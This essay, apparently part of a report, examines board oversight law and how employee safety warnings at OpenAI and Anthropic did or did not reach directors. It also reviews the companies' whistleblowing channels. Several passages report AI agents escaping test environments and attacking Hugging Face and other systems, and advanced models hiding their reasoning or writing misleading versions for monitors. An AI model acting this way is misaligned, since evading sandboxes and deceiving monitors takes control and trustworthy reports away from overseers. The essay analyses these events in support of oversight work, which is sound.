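Courts have not settled whether the duty covers dangers that break no law, and at AI companies this could decide most cases. In *Marchand*, the Delaware Supreme Court described a duty to monitor a company's operational viability as well as its legal compliance, which sounds broad enough to include an unsafe model. Later judges have been more cautious. In *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2022), stockholders of the software company SolarWinds sued after hackers used its product to break into customers' systems. The judge dismissed the claim and observed that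 successful oversight cases had involved violations of law. *Sidley Discusses Limits to Caremark Claims* (Sultanian, 2026) describes a more recent ruling that the duty centres on internal compliance. In the second Boeing case, the stockholders' failure to allege that the production targets were illegal also counted against them, according to Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026).

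*The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*, from the Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics, finds a broader duty in *Bingle*. In its interpretation, the duty can extend to a risk that no law covers if the company depends heavily on the part of the business involved, the risk is widespread, and non-binding standards call for action. Frontier AI would probably meet all three conditions, but no court has yet applied them to an AI developer.

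New statutes may make the question less important. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* argues that boards of companies that deploy self-improving AI already risk liability under the duty of oversight, and compares that risk with SB 53. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so skipping a promised test can now be a legal violation as well as a bad decision. Stockholders would still have a weak claim over a danger that the framework does not mention.

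Even a successful claim would do little for people outside the company. Any damages go to the company for its own losses, so harm to the public counts only to the extent that it costs the company money. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is also part of a nonprofit, which has no stockholders who could sue. The threat of such lawsuits gives boards a reason to set up reporting systems, but it is a poor substitute for directors wanting to know about the risks.

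### Directors who prefer not to know

Some directors may not want to know about risks, because a written warning obliges them to respond and could later be evidence against them. This worry has some basis in *Brewer v. Turner*, a recent Delaware case described by the National Law Review. A bank's former deputy general counsel wrote to the board that the bank's overdraft practices violated federal regulations, and alleged that the directors already knew this and were looking for ways to replace the revenue before ending the practices. The directors took some steps to investigate, but the court still found that the allegations could amount to bad faith.

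Avoiding information is no safer, because a board with no reporting system breaches the first part of *Stone*. The second Boeing ruling also makes it less risky to be well informed, since directors who received a great deal of bad news and responded to it won their case. Ignorance offers legal protection mainly to directors who expect that they would not act on a warning.

It is much harder to hold directors liable for a subtler kind of avoidance, in which the board has a committee and reads its reports but never asks whether researchers would recognise their own findings in them. Pierluigi Matera writes on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026) that Delaware law protects good-faith reliance on competent experts but not blind reliance. Under the broader reading in a post from the University of Oxford Faculty of Law (2026), directors must also ensure that credible warnings move up and nobody suppresses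 them. Both are scholars' readings, and neither Boeing ruling required directors to test their information in this way. It is also very difficult to prove that someone deliberately failed to ask a question.

Other industries have tried to address this with rules instead of lawsuits. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a paper on managing the risks of frontier AI, points to nuclear energy, where governance frameworks aim to prevent the "strategic overlooking" of risks. For AI companies, the closest equivalent is a law that requires certain reports to go to directors whether or not they ask for them.

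### Whether better information changes decisions

Information is useful to a board only if some possible message would change its decision. Suppose a delay causes a loss of 1 and gives the company time to find and fix any hazard, while releasing a hazardous model causes a loss of 10. If 20 of 100 releases are hazardous and there are no false alarms, the losses are as follows.

| What the board does | Cost over 100 releases |
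|---|---|
| Delays every release | 100 |
| Releases unless warned, at a reporting rate of 0.26 | 153 |
| Releases unless warned, at a reporting rate of 0.77 | 61 |

At the lower reporting rate, the board would do better to delay every model, even when it hears no concerns, but at the higher rate it can release most models on time and still avoid most of the damage. The two policies do equally well at a reporting rate of about 0.56, so a board should change its default if its company's rate rises above that point.

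The result is different for catastrophes. If releasing a hazardous model is 1,000 times as bad as a delay, silence justifies a release only when the reporting rate is above 99%, which no company should expect to reach. Directors who fear harm on that scale need positive evidence that the model is safe, not just an absence of complaints. A higher reporting rate would still help, because employees also know where that evidence is weak.

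All this assumes that directors act on what they hear. NASA headquarters let the shuttle keep flying after being briefed on O-ring damage, but Boeing's board agreed to slow production, and OpenAI's safety committee has asked for delays. These examples show that information sometimes changes a decision, though not how often.

Even if a board overrides a warning, better reporting leaves a record that the directors knew about it. Regulators, courts and later directors can then see whether the company had a problem with information or judgement. If the warning never reached the board, they first have to find out where it stopped, as the Challenger commission did.

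## Warnings, dismissals and boards at AI companies, 2023 to 2026

After the Challenger accident, a commission questioned the people who had handled the engineers' warning and found the level at which it stopped. Nobody has done this publicly for an AI company. Outsiders depend on court testimony, journalists' sources, open letters and company statements, most of which come from people with something at stake. These sources are enough to follow the best-known cases through the five steps (noticing, voicing, forwarding, receipt and action), although in several cases the evidence does not extend to the board.

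### OpenAI's directors and their chief executive, 2023

When OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, they did not say what he had kept from them. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and one of the four directors who removed him, gave examples in a podcast in May 2024. She said that the board had learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter, that Altman had not told directors he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and that he had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. OpenAI has said that his ownership of the fund was temporary and that he had no financial interest in it.

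The journalist Keach Hagey, who published a book about Altman in 2025, describes an earlier incident in which Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India in late 2022, before the model's release and without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. OpenAI's independent directors learned of this only when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting. Neither Altman nor the company's president had mentioned it at the meeting.

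The evidence that led to Altman's dismissal also came from insiders. According to Toner, two executives began telling directors in October 2023 about experiences with Altman that they had not felt comfortable sharing before, and supplied screenshots and documents. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist and a director, testified about this two years later in a deposition for *Musk v. Altman*. He had written a 52-page memo at the independent directors' request, mostly with screenshots from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and sent it in a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He had considered Altman's removal for at least a year, but waited until most of the board was no longer obviously friendly with Altman.

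Sutskever sat on the board and still kept quiet for about a year because he did not expect the other directors to act. A junior engineer with the same concern would have had even less reason to speak. Sutskever also testified that he had relied on Murati for much of what the directors received, and that he had since learned how important firsthand knowledge is in such matters. Reports usually become weaker as they pass up an organization, but secondhand reports can also overstate the evidence.

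More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Murati and Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Employees' support for Altman was probably weaker than the number of signatures suggests, because colleagues could see who had signed and a planned sale of employees' shares was at risk. The directors had also said so little about their reasons for firing Altman that staff could not judge the decision on its merits.

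The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, but OpenAI published only a summary, in March 2024. According to the summary, WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its discretion after trust in Altman broke down, and that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It also found that the board had not acted out of concern about product safety, security or the pace of development. Bret Taylor, the new chair, cited these findings when he responded to Toner's remarks on a podcast.

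WilmerHale's findings and Toner's account could both be true, because directors can lose trust in what a chief executive tells them about safety without having a particular dangerous product in mind. However, OpenAI has never published the full review, so outsiders cannot check how WilmerHale dealt with Toner's claim about safety processes.

Before October 2023, OpenAI's board mainly lacked information. Afterwards it had enough information to make a decision and the legal authority to carry it out, but it lacked the support of the staff and investors the company depended on. WilmerHale found that the directors had not expected their decision to destabilise the company. They knew what two or three executives thought of Altman but very little about what the other 700 or so employees would do.

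### A resignation and a security memo, 2024

Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024. He and Sutskever had led its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Leike wrote in a public statement, quoted in Fortune (2024), that "safety culture and processes" had lost out to "shiny products". He had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its core priorities for some time, and he said his team had struggled to get the computing power it needed. Altman replied that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do.

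Leike had raised his concern with people who could act on it, and by his account they did not. His complaint was about priorities, so it is closer to a description of the safety climate than to a report of a hazard. It is not known whether he took it to the board. Within two weeks, OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee and gave it 90 days to evaluate the company's processes and safeguards. That may have been a response to Leike, but it was also a natural step for a company that had just started training a new model.

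Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for advanced AI, also left in October 2024, citing limits on what he could publish as one reason. In June 2024, a group made up mostly of current and former OpenAI employees had published a letter asking AI companies for a way to raise concerns anonymously with their boards and with regulators. According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and the new committee.

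Leopold Aschenbrenner, another member of the superalignment team, says he did reach the board. He had written a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to keep foreign spies from stealing its models or methods. He first showed it to colleagues and a few leaders, and after a serious security incident some weeks later, he gave it to about two directors, who pressed management about security. He says the company formally warned him for going to the board and, when it dismissed him in April 2024, told him the memo was a major reason. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #8*, also lists Aschenbrenner's refusal to sign the 2023 letter against the board among the events behind his dismissal, but stresses that this is only Aschenbrenner's side of the story.

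OpenAI accused Aschenbrenner of leaking information. He said the alleged leak was a document on preparing for advanced AI, which he had checked for sensitive information and then shared with outside researchers for feedback. OpenAI said the concerns he had raised did not lead to his dismissal, and that it disagreed with his description of its security.

If Aschenbrenner's account is right, his memo passed all five steps, and his colleagues had reason to conclude that going to a director works but can get you fired. In the simple model of an employee's choice, this would have raised both the chance of being heeded and the chance of a loss. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) reports, citing five people familiar with the matter, that some other staff had raised security concerns internally even before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022.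 Several former employees were not surprised when OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room.

### E-mails about monitoring, 2026

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a vice president for product policy who had argued against a planned ChatGPT mode for erotic conversations. The Wall Street Journal reported that she doubted the company could keep such material away from minors. OpenAI said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male colleague, and that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. She called the accusation false. Her objection had reached management, but it is not known whether it reached the board or contributed to her dismissal.

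That spring or earlier, two employees e-mailed top executives about a more immediate danger. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, DT Next's reprint of a September New York Times investigation, describes the e-mails, which Times reporters had seen. The employees worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time. According to the employees, the company added no security measures. Months later, OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face.

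This warning got through the first two steps intact and reached people who could have acted on it. They chose not to, and there is no public evidence that any director saw the e-mails. If the Safety and Security Committee had known about them, it might have demanded better monitoring, or it might have agreed with the executives. OpenAI employees told the Times that Greg Brockman, the company's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the daily security decisions, and that Altman was not closely involved. So even a warning addressed to the chief executive might have gone to someone else.

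Hindsight makes the e-mails look more important than they may have seemed at the time. Executives of a large AI company probably get many warnings, and nobody has published the ones that proved wrong. But if the Times describes the reply correctly, the executives cited the launch date rather than saying that the monitoring was good enough. Zohar and Luria's theory implies that such a reply worsens the safety climate among those who see it.

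OpenAI has since provided some evidence that the two employees were right to focus on monitoring. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October the company ran records of the attack through its new monitors, which flagged the breach more than 30 hours in advance. The test was easier than the real task because the people who built the monitors already knew about the attack. An alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it, and two weeks before the attack OpenAI's responders had looked at suspicious activity and let the evaluation continue.

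OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Times that the company takes all security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. OpenAI had not mentioned the e-mails when it replied on 31 August to questions from Greg Casar, a Democratic member of Congress. Perhaps whoever drafted the reply did not know about them either.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he calls the attack the predictable result of a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. He also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own policies, and that in the weeks before the attack it "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped. OpenAI needs better detection if staff missed the signs, but that won't help if managers ignored them.

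No court has ruled on these allegations. In AP's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Pusateri replied that the suit seemed to single out OpenAI over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports. Bonta is also suing the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, whose board includes the Safety and Security Committee, so the case may reveal what the committee knew.

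The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, during the same weeks. OpenAI disputes this. A separate team for catastrophic risks makes it clear who is responsible for its findings. If the preparedness team's members moved to teams that build models, their findings would probably have to pass through managers who are also responsible for launch dates, as the O-ring findings did at Thiokol.

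### The dismissals of October 2026

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the main technical contact for METR, the nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine the attack. The fullest account is *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times.

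Their main concern was that AI developers would lose the ability to follow how models reason. Current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, which people and software can read for signs of misbehaviour. Some new designs would let models do more of this reasoning internally, where nobody can read it. By August, Balesni and others had written a proposal that AI companies agree not to build such designs. Balesni says he shared it with colleagues and discussed it with a senior executive and a board member. Korbak had separately objected within OpenAI that METR would get too little access for its investigation.

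By Balesni's account, his warning therefore reached at least one director before the dismissals. What the director did with it is unknown.

On 1 September, the news site The Information claimed that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI looked for the source of the leak, and its security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had turned on disappearing messages in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. A week later OpenAI dismissed all three researchers.

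The two sides disagree about the reasons:

| | What the researcher says OpenAI told them | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He had communicated with METR, or a third party, through unsanctioned channels | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | He had spoken too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Wang | She had repeatedly accessed an executive's e-mail | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access nearly a year earlier, opened one message by mistake and reported it |

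Greenblatt denies leaking anything confidential to The Information. OpenAI told the Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. It also said it had no problem with Wang's access itself. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports OpenAI's claim that each of the three had violated policies more than once, in ways that went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI has not published details of the violations, and the researchers say they never received a written explanation.

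On 8 October the three published a four-page letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee and the internal Safety Advisory Group. These are presumably the "various safety oversight groups" that *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) mentions. The letter asked OpenAI to keep its models' reasoning readable, honour its promise to let outside evaluators in, and protect open discussion between its own researchers and external ones. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the letter's complaint that such abrupt dismissals "are chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past".

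The public answer came from OpenAI's research leaders, not from the committee. In a statement reprinted in full by The Indian Express (2026), they wrote that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They agreed that AI companies need an industry-wide commitment to keep models monitorable, and denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. The committee may have looked into the matter privately, but the answer staff saw came from management, even though the letter to the committee's directors had alleged that employees were now afraid to inform them.

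OpenAI's explanation is plausible. Its research is valuable, it had just suffered a leak, and self-deleting messages would worry any investigator. The researchers had also spoken their minds for months without losing their jobs. But OpenAI gave them different reasons, none in writing, and all three had pressed for things that could slow or expose the company's work. Without the investigation's findings, an outsider can't tell which side is right. Both may be partly right, because an employer can apply a genuine rule more strictly to people it finds inconvenient.

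The effect on their colleagues depends less on OpenAI's real reasons than on what those colleagues believe. Employees who know that three researchers were fired after talking to outsiders, but not which rule they broke, can't tell which outside conversations are safe, so the only safe choice is to have none. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties and to raise safety concerns. In The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, Wang worries that employees will be too afraid to tell auditors what is really going on. OpenAI could have reduced this fear by telling staff exactly which kinds of contact it allows, without publishing anything about the three researchers.

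It is uncertain whether fear spread, because frightened colleagues had more reason than others to contact Korbak, and no survey has compared the mood before and after the dismissals. In November, more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic still talked to a reporter, but anonymously. The dismissals may have made employees less willing to speak under their own names without stopping them from speaking altogether.

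On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Casar wrote to Altman about the dismissals. Constantin reports that they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They wanted answers by 13 November and a promise not to dismiss employees who share safety information. That promise would be hard to make without exceptions, because almost anything about a frontier model can count as safety information.

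Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI engaged four outside evaluators in November, and that one of them, Apollo Research, must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee OpenAI has not approved in advance. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable. The conditions would probably not reassure an employee who shared Korbak's fears either.

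### Anthropic and the letter on pacing

In July 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking for an internationally coordinated slowdown to give safety research time to catch up. According to the letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Wang had coined the term "pacing". The open letter was unusual because its signatories included people from competing companies. Employees had also organised on this scale in 2023, when OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, but that was to defend their chief executive against a board that was worried about his honesty.

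Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned publicly in early September, warning that some AI researchers saw a meaningful chance of their products wiping out humanity. He told the Journal that METR's report on the Hugging Face attack had shaken him. That report was an outside investigation of events at a different company, so his case is little evidence of how Anthropic handles hazards that its own employees find. It is not publicly known whether he first took his concern to Anthropic's board or to the trust that elects most of its directors.

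Within days of Coxon's resignation, Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, both endorsed the idea of pacing. The order of events suggests that public pressure helped, though the attack and the July letter had already given both men reason to reconsider. Endorsing the idea is much easier than slowing down. Altman later praised a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist for industry-wide limits on AI development as the company's most important publication in a while.

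Mills (2026) reported on 24 November, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' most powerful internal models could be released safely. Some of her sources thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Her sources said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote down a misleading version for the people monitoring them. Several employees felt that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and some feared that executives would put profits first.

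OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The company said it may slow down or hold back even when this is costly, and that it had delayed the start of training for a recent model to improve security.

Mills does not say how many of her sources worked at each company, and some worked at neither, so her report can't support a comparison between OpenAI and Anthropic. It does establish that the fear isn't limited to people who have left. At Anthropic, part of the concern is official, since the company's alignment lead wrote publicly in September that development was becoming too fast to keep safe. Anthropic's directors have very likely heard this general worry, but they may not know about a specific failed test or postponed safeguard.

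According to DT Next, Google, Meta and Anthropic have all disclosed that their models escaped test environments and attacked other systems without the companies' knowledge. Much less is public about what Google and Meta employees had said beforehand than about what OpenAI employees had said. This may be because the safety climate at Google and Meta is better, or because their employees are less willing to talk to journalists.

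### Whether open dissent is a good sign

Employees may dissent in public because they feel free to speak or because they have given up on speaking internally. Whether the company could have granted the request by itself helps distinguish the two. No single board can slow down the whole industry, so employees who want that have good reason to address governments and competitors in public. The July letter is therefore compatible with excellent internal channels. Two employees asked for better monitoring of their own company's tests, something their executives could have ordered that day. When a request like this appears in a newspaper, it is good evidence that internal channels failed at least once.

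The speaker's personal risk also matters. Someone who signs a letter with a thousand others, stating an opinion that chief executives will soon endorse, is much better protected than someone who reports that a particular manager skipped a test. Anthropic and OpenAI could have many signatories and still have few employees who would make such a report.

OpenAI's research leaders said that debates about safety happen every day at the company and are "often spirited and highly critical". This may well be true, but it describes psychological safety, whereas safety climate depends on what happens after the debate. Leike and the people who wrote the monitoring e-mails had no trouble expressing their views. They complained that the schedule or the product took priority anyway. Frank arguments within a company can mislead its board, because directors who hear that people argue freely may assume that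 the arguments affect decisions.

Directors are still no better off when employees keep quiet, because open dissent at least lets them learn that there is a disagreement and ask about it. A board that reacts to public criticism only by looking for the person who leaked will hear less criticism and learn less about disagreements inside the company.

### How the warnings reached directors

The public record contains several cases in which a director received a warning or probably did, and in all of them an employee or executive had gone to the board directly:

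| Warning | How it reached a director | Known response |
|---|---|---|
| Unapproved test of GPT-4, 2022 | An employee told a director in a hallway | None known at the time |
| Evidence about Altman, 2023 | Executives gave it to independent directors | Dismissal, reversed within days |
| Aschenbrenner's memo on security | He gave it to directors | Directors pressed management, he says |
| Leike's disagreement over priorities, 2024 | Not known | Not known |
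| E-mails about monitoring, 2026 | Not known | Executives kept to the schedule |
| Balesni's proposal on readable reasoning, 2026 | He discussed it with a director | Not known |

No contested warning in these cases is known to have reached the board through the ordinary management line. Some warnings may reach boards this way without becoming public, because nobody has a reason to call a journalist when managers forward a warning and the board deals with it. Kolter's testimony about delays suggests that some unwelcome information does reach the board through management. A board could test this for itself by counting how many of the serious concerns it received in the past year came from management before an employee, a reporter or a regulator raised them.

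The cases are also a poor sample of AI companies. Most come from OpenAI, which is large, closely watched and has many former employees who speak publicly. Journalists look for conflict, and people who lost their jobs have a grievance and time to talk about it. Employers often can't discuss personnel matters, even when the facts would help them. Almost every one of these dismissals has two explanations, and no court or independent investigator has published a finding about the real reason for any of them.

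They also mostly concern people who spoke. They leave out employees who noticed a hazard and told nobody, and those whose team lead talked them out of reporting it. Even adding every similar warning to these six would not give the reporting rate, because that also requires the number of hazards that employees noticed.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could now begin to estimate the company's reporting rate. According to Bonta's complaint, OpenAI has told his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. For each incident, the committee could find out when an employee first noticed something, whom that person told, and when the committee itself heard of it. OpenAI may have discovered some of the incidents only when it went back through old logs, and those would have to be counted separately as hazards that nobody noticed in time. The committee could base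 its estimate on the rest.

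## Internal channels for raising concerns

In a June 2024 letter usually called "Right to Warn", OpenAI employees and others asked for a "verifiably anonymous process" for raising concerns, as quoted in AIWI's *AI Companies*. The process would let current and former employees reach the company's board, regulators, and an independent organisation with relevant expertise.

The hotline in OpenAI's reply is the Integrity Line, which OpenAI (2026) dates to April 2024. It met only part of the request, because the signatories also wanted recipients outside management and proof that nobody could identify the sender. OpenAI and Anthropic have since published rules for their internal channels, so outsiders can compare them with the letter's requests.

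### The choices behind a channel

An internal channel can make it more likely that someone acts on an employee's concern and less likely that the employee suffers for raising it. The channel's rules also affect how much of a report reaches a director.

Much depends on who receives the report. A company's lawyers must protect the company, not the person who writes to them. For this reason the National Whistleblower Center, a US nonprofit, advises insiders to generally avoid internal channels, especially those run by a legal department, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). A recipient who also approves launches has the same conflict of interest as Thiokol's managers. A compliance team has less at stake in any one launch, but it needs experts to explain how serious a report is, and the people who know a model best are often the ones building it.

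Anonymity makes retaliation less likely but can make a report harder to use. Someone who gets an unsigned note that a model "hides things" can't ask the sender which model it was or how many tests showed it. Two-way systems give the sender a private mailbox for answering such questions without revealing a name. Even these offer little protection if only three people ran the test, because the report's content narrows the sender to those three.

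An internal channel that accepts only reports of legal violations excludes many dangers of new models, since they break no law. If the channel accepts any safety concern, it will also attract ordinary disagreements, which someone has to sort from the serious warnings.

Deadlines keep reports from disappearing, but a fixed deadline may not help when a launch is near. If a company plans to release a model in two weeks, a reply due within 30 days could arrive after the launch. A board would gain more from a rule that directors must hear about every open report on a model before they approve the model's release.

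Published policies generally forbid retaliation, but AIWI warns that such a promise creates no legal right unless the company explicitly grants one, and that US employment contracts typically let the company dismiss people at will. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) cites figures from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, which rewards some whistleblowers. Of the successful whistleblowers, 75% had first reported internally, as had 95% of the people in the retaliation cases that the SEC documented. These figures describe different groups. If they described the same one, people who first reported internally would be about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as those who did not, but the real ratio may be quite different. Part of the gap is to be expected, since a company can't retaliate over a report it doesn't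 know about.

An appeal lets an independent second reviewer reopen a report that was wrongly closed. Suppose the first reviewers wrongly close 30% of serious reports, and the second reviewer would reopen half of those. If everyone appeals, the share that stays wrongly closed falls to 15%, but if only one person in five appeals, it falls only to 27%. Reporting directly to a director avoids the intermediate levels. Directors who accept every report will get many false alarms, so companies may prefer to reserve this route for appeals and for reports about executives.

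Besides its reporting policy, a company can publish how many reports it received and resolved, how many were anonymous, and how many of the people who made them later left the company. AIWI calls publishing the policy "Level 1" transparency and publishing these figures "Level 2". Employees can use the figures to judge whether reporting works without having to risk trying it.

### One safety concern at OpenAI

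Suppose the invented researcher whose model switched off its activity log works at OpenAI and learns that the board's slide listed no problems. Under the Raising Concerns Policy that OpenAI (2026) adopted in January, her concern would take the following route.

1. She first raises it through ordinary work, for example with her manager or at a launch meeting. OpenAI prefers this because safety questions take a lot of context to judge.
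2. If that fails, or she feels uncomfortable doing it, she can go to the Compliance team or use the Integrity Line, which Compliance manages. OpenAI states that it cannot access metadata that would identify an anonymous sender, and it can still exchange messages with her.
3. Compliance reviews the concern with experts on the subject. AIWI points out that it is unclear whether these experts work for OpenAI.
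4. Compliance and the experts may conclude that the right people are already dealing with the decision. Otherwise they may refer the concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC).
5. Compliance tells her when the review is over.

The fourth step determines whether directors hear anything. Compliance has to find out "whether the right decision makers" had enough information. In the example, the launch manager knew that the log had failed in 3% of runs. Compliance can close the matter if it considers him the right decision maker, but if it considers the directors the right ones, it has to tell them, because their slide left the problem out. OpenAI's policy does not settle which reading is correct.

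OpenAI's review of AI safety concerns also has no deadline. The company promises only to follow up when the review has ended, and stresses that it is not a formal investigation. Under its misconduct rules, by contrast, OpenAI aims to acknowledge reports within two business days and normally promises an update within 30 days.

Misconduct and safety concerns are hard to tell apart. OpenAI counts intentionally violating an AI safety policy as misconduct, but its examples of safety concerns include noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework. If a researcher credibly accuses a launch manager of deliberately skipping a required test, an investigator gathers documents and interviews the people involved, and OpenAI may notify the board's Audit Committee. If she reports only that a model misbehaved, her report gets a slower, less formal review. An employee who wants a prompt answer therefore has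 a reason to accuse a colleague, which many people are reluctant to do.

The current policy is still a clear improvement on the one that OpenAI (2024) published in October of that year:

| | October 2024 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 3 pages | 13 pages |
| Team that answers questions about the policy | Legal | Compliance |
| Objection to a launch that alleges no misconduct | Goes to the team responsible for the subject | Compliance and experts can review it as a safety concern |
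| Board committees that may hear of a report | Audit Committee | Audit Committee or SSC |
| Feedback to the reporter | Case by case | Deadlines for misconduct; notice at the end of a safety review |
| Ban on trying to identify anonymous reporters | Yes | None in the main text |

The new rules give the researcher's objection a chance of reaching the SSC, whereas under the 2024 rules it could have gone straight back to the people planning the launch. But OpenAI's main text no longer prohibits staff from trying to identify anonymous reporters. OpenAI relies instead on being unable to see the metadata. An explicit ban would also cover attempts to identify someone from the contents of a report.

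AIWI had evaluated the 2024 policy and sent OpenAI its findings. In a preliminary assessment of the new policy, AIWI judged that OpenAI had largely or partly addressed 8 of its 13 recommendations, including 3 of the 5 it considered critical. OpenAI told AIWI that it was already revising the policy when the findings arrived, so the changes may not be due to AIWI's advice. The count also somewhat overstates the progress, because AIWI includes the new deadlines among the critical improvements without mentioning that they don't cover safety concerns.

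AIWI found several remaining gaps:

- OpenAI does not explain how independent Compliance is from the legal department, human resources and executives.
- Employees who disagree with an outcome have no stated right to appeal or to take the matter to the SSC themselves.
- Only the appendix for the European Union requires the reporter's consent before OpenAI shares information that could identify them.
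- OpenAI does not describe how it measures whether the system works, or any regular reports to the board about its use.

OpenAI's written policy omits several steps that California requires, including quarterly reports to directors, though the AI Whistleblower Initiative acknowledges that OpenAI may do some of this in practice. Without regular reports to the board, a Safety and Security Committee that receives one referral a year cannot tell whether Compliance received one safety report or fifty.

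In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, OpenAI said that employees could submit reports to a board member or board committee. Neither version of OpenAI's policy lists that option among the ways to raise a concern, so employees who rely on the policy alone will probably not know about it.

### Anthropic's channel for broken commitments

Anthropic's published channel is narrower and covers suspected violations of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Anthropic published the channel's rules in December 2025. AIWI counts Anthropic as the second major AI company to publish such rules and the first to do so without pressure from a scandal or regulator.

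An Anthropic employee can report anonymously through software from NAVEX, a compliance company. The report goes to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was Jared Kaplan when AIWI described the rules. If it concerns the officer's own behaviour, it goes to Anthropic's president instead. According to Anthropic's (2026) change log for its framework, a February 2026 update added more reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation. This could help employees who stay silent because they are unsure whether they have understood a rule.

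The RSO has a conflict of interest in some cases. The RSP also makes the officer responsible for approving decisions to develop and deploy models, and for interpreting the framework where it is unclear. The officer and the chief executive together decide whether a model's risk assessment is adequate. An employee who thinks an assessment left out a failed test may therefore have to report this to someone who approved the assessment. A report about the officer avoids that problem, but it goes to another executive.

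The narrow scope also means that employees can report fewer things as violations when Anthropic promises less in its framework. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) criticises Anthropic for weakening its commitments to pause in version 3.0 of the RSP, which took effect in February. Anthropic may now be able to continue training a model in circumstances where it had once promised to stop, without violating the policy, even if the danger is the same.

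Employees have other ways to raise concerns that don't involve a broken commitment. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists an emergency system for incidents involving harmful uses of its services and a general forum for suggesting safety improvements. Anthropic also told the Future of Life Institute that its whistleblowing rules cover credible safety concerns even when no specific policy has been broken. Anthropic had not made these broader rules public when it answered, so outsiders could not check who receives such a report or what happens next.

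Another provision of the RSP may do more to inform Anthropic's board than the hotline does. The company publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months and asks employees to criticise the draft. After approving the report, the chief executive and the RSO must promptly send it, their decisions and the internal feedback to both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. A researcher's objection can therefore reach directors and trustees without an accusation or a special request. If it arrives in the researcher's own words, it also avoids being softened by several managers' summaries.

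The weakness of this arrangement is that directors usually get the feedback after executives have approved the report. Anthropic requires the board and the Trust to approve a report themselves only when the case for going ahead depends largely on the argument that its models add little to the risk competitors already create. The process also doesn't protect the identity of someone who criticises a draft under their own name.

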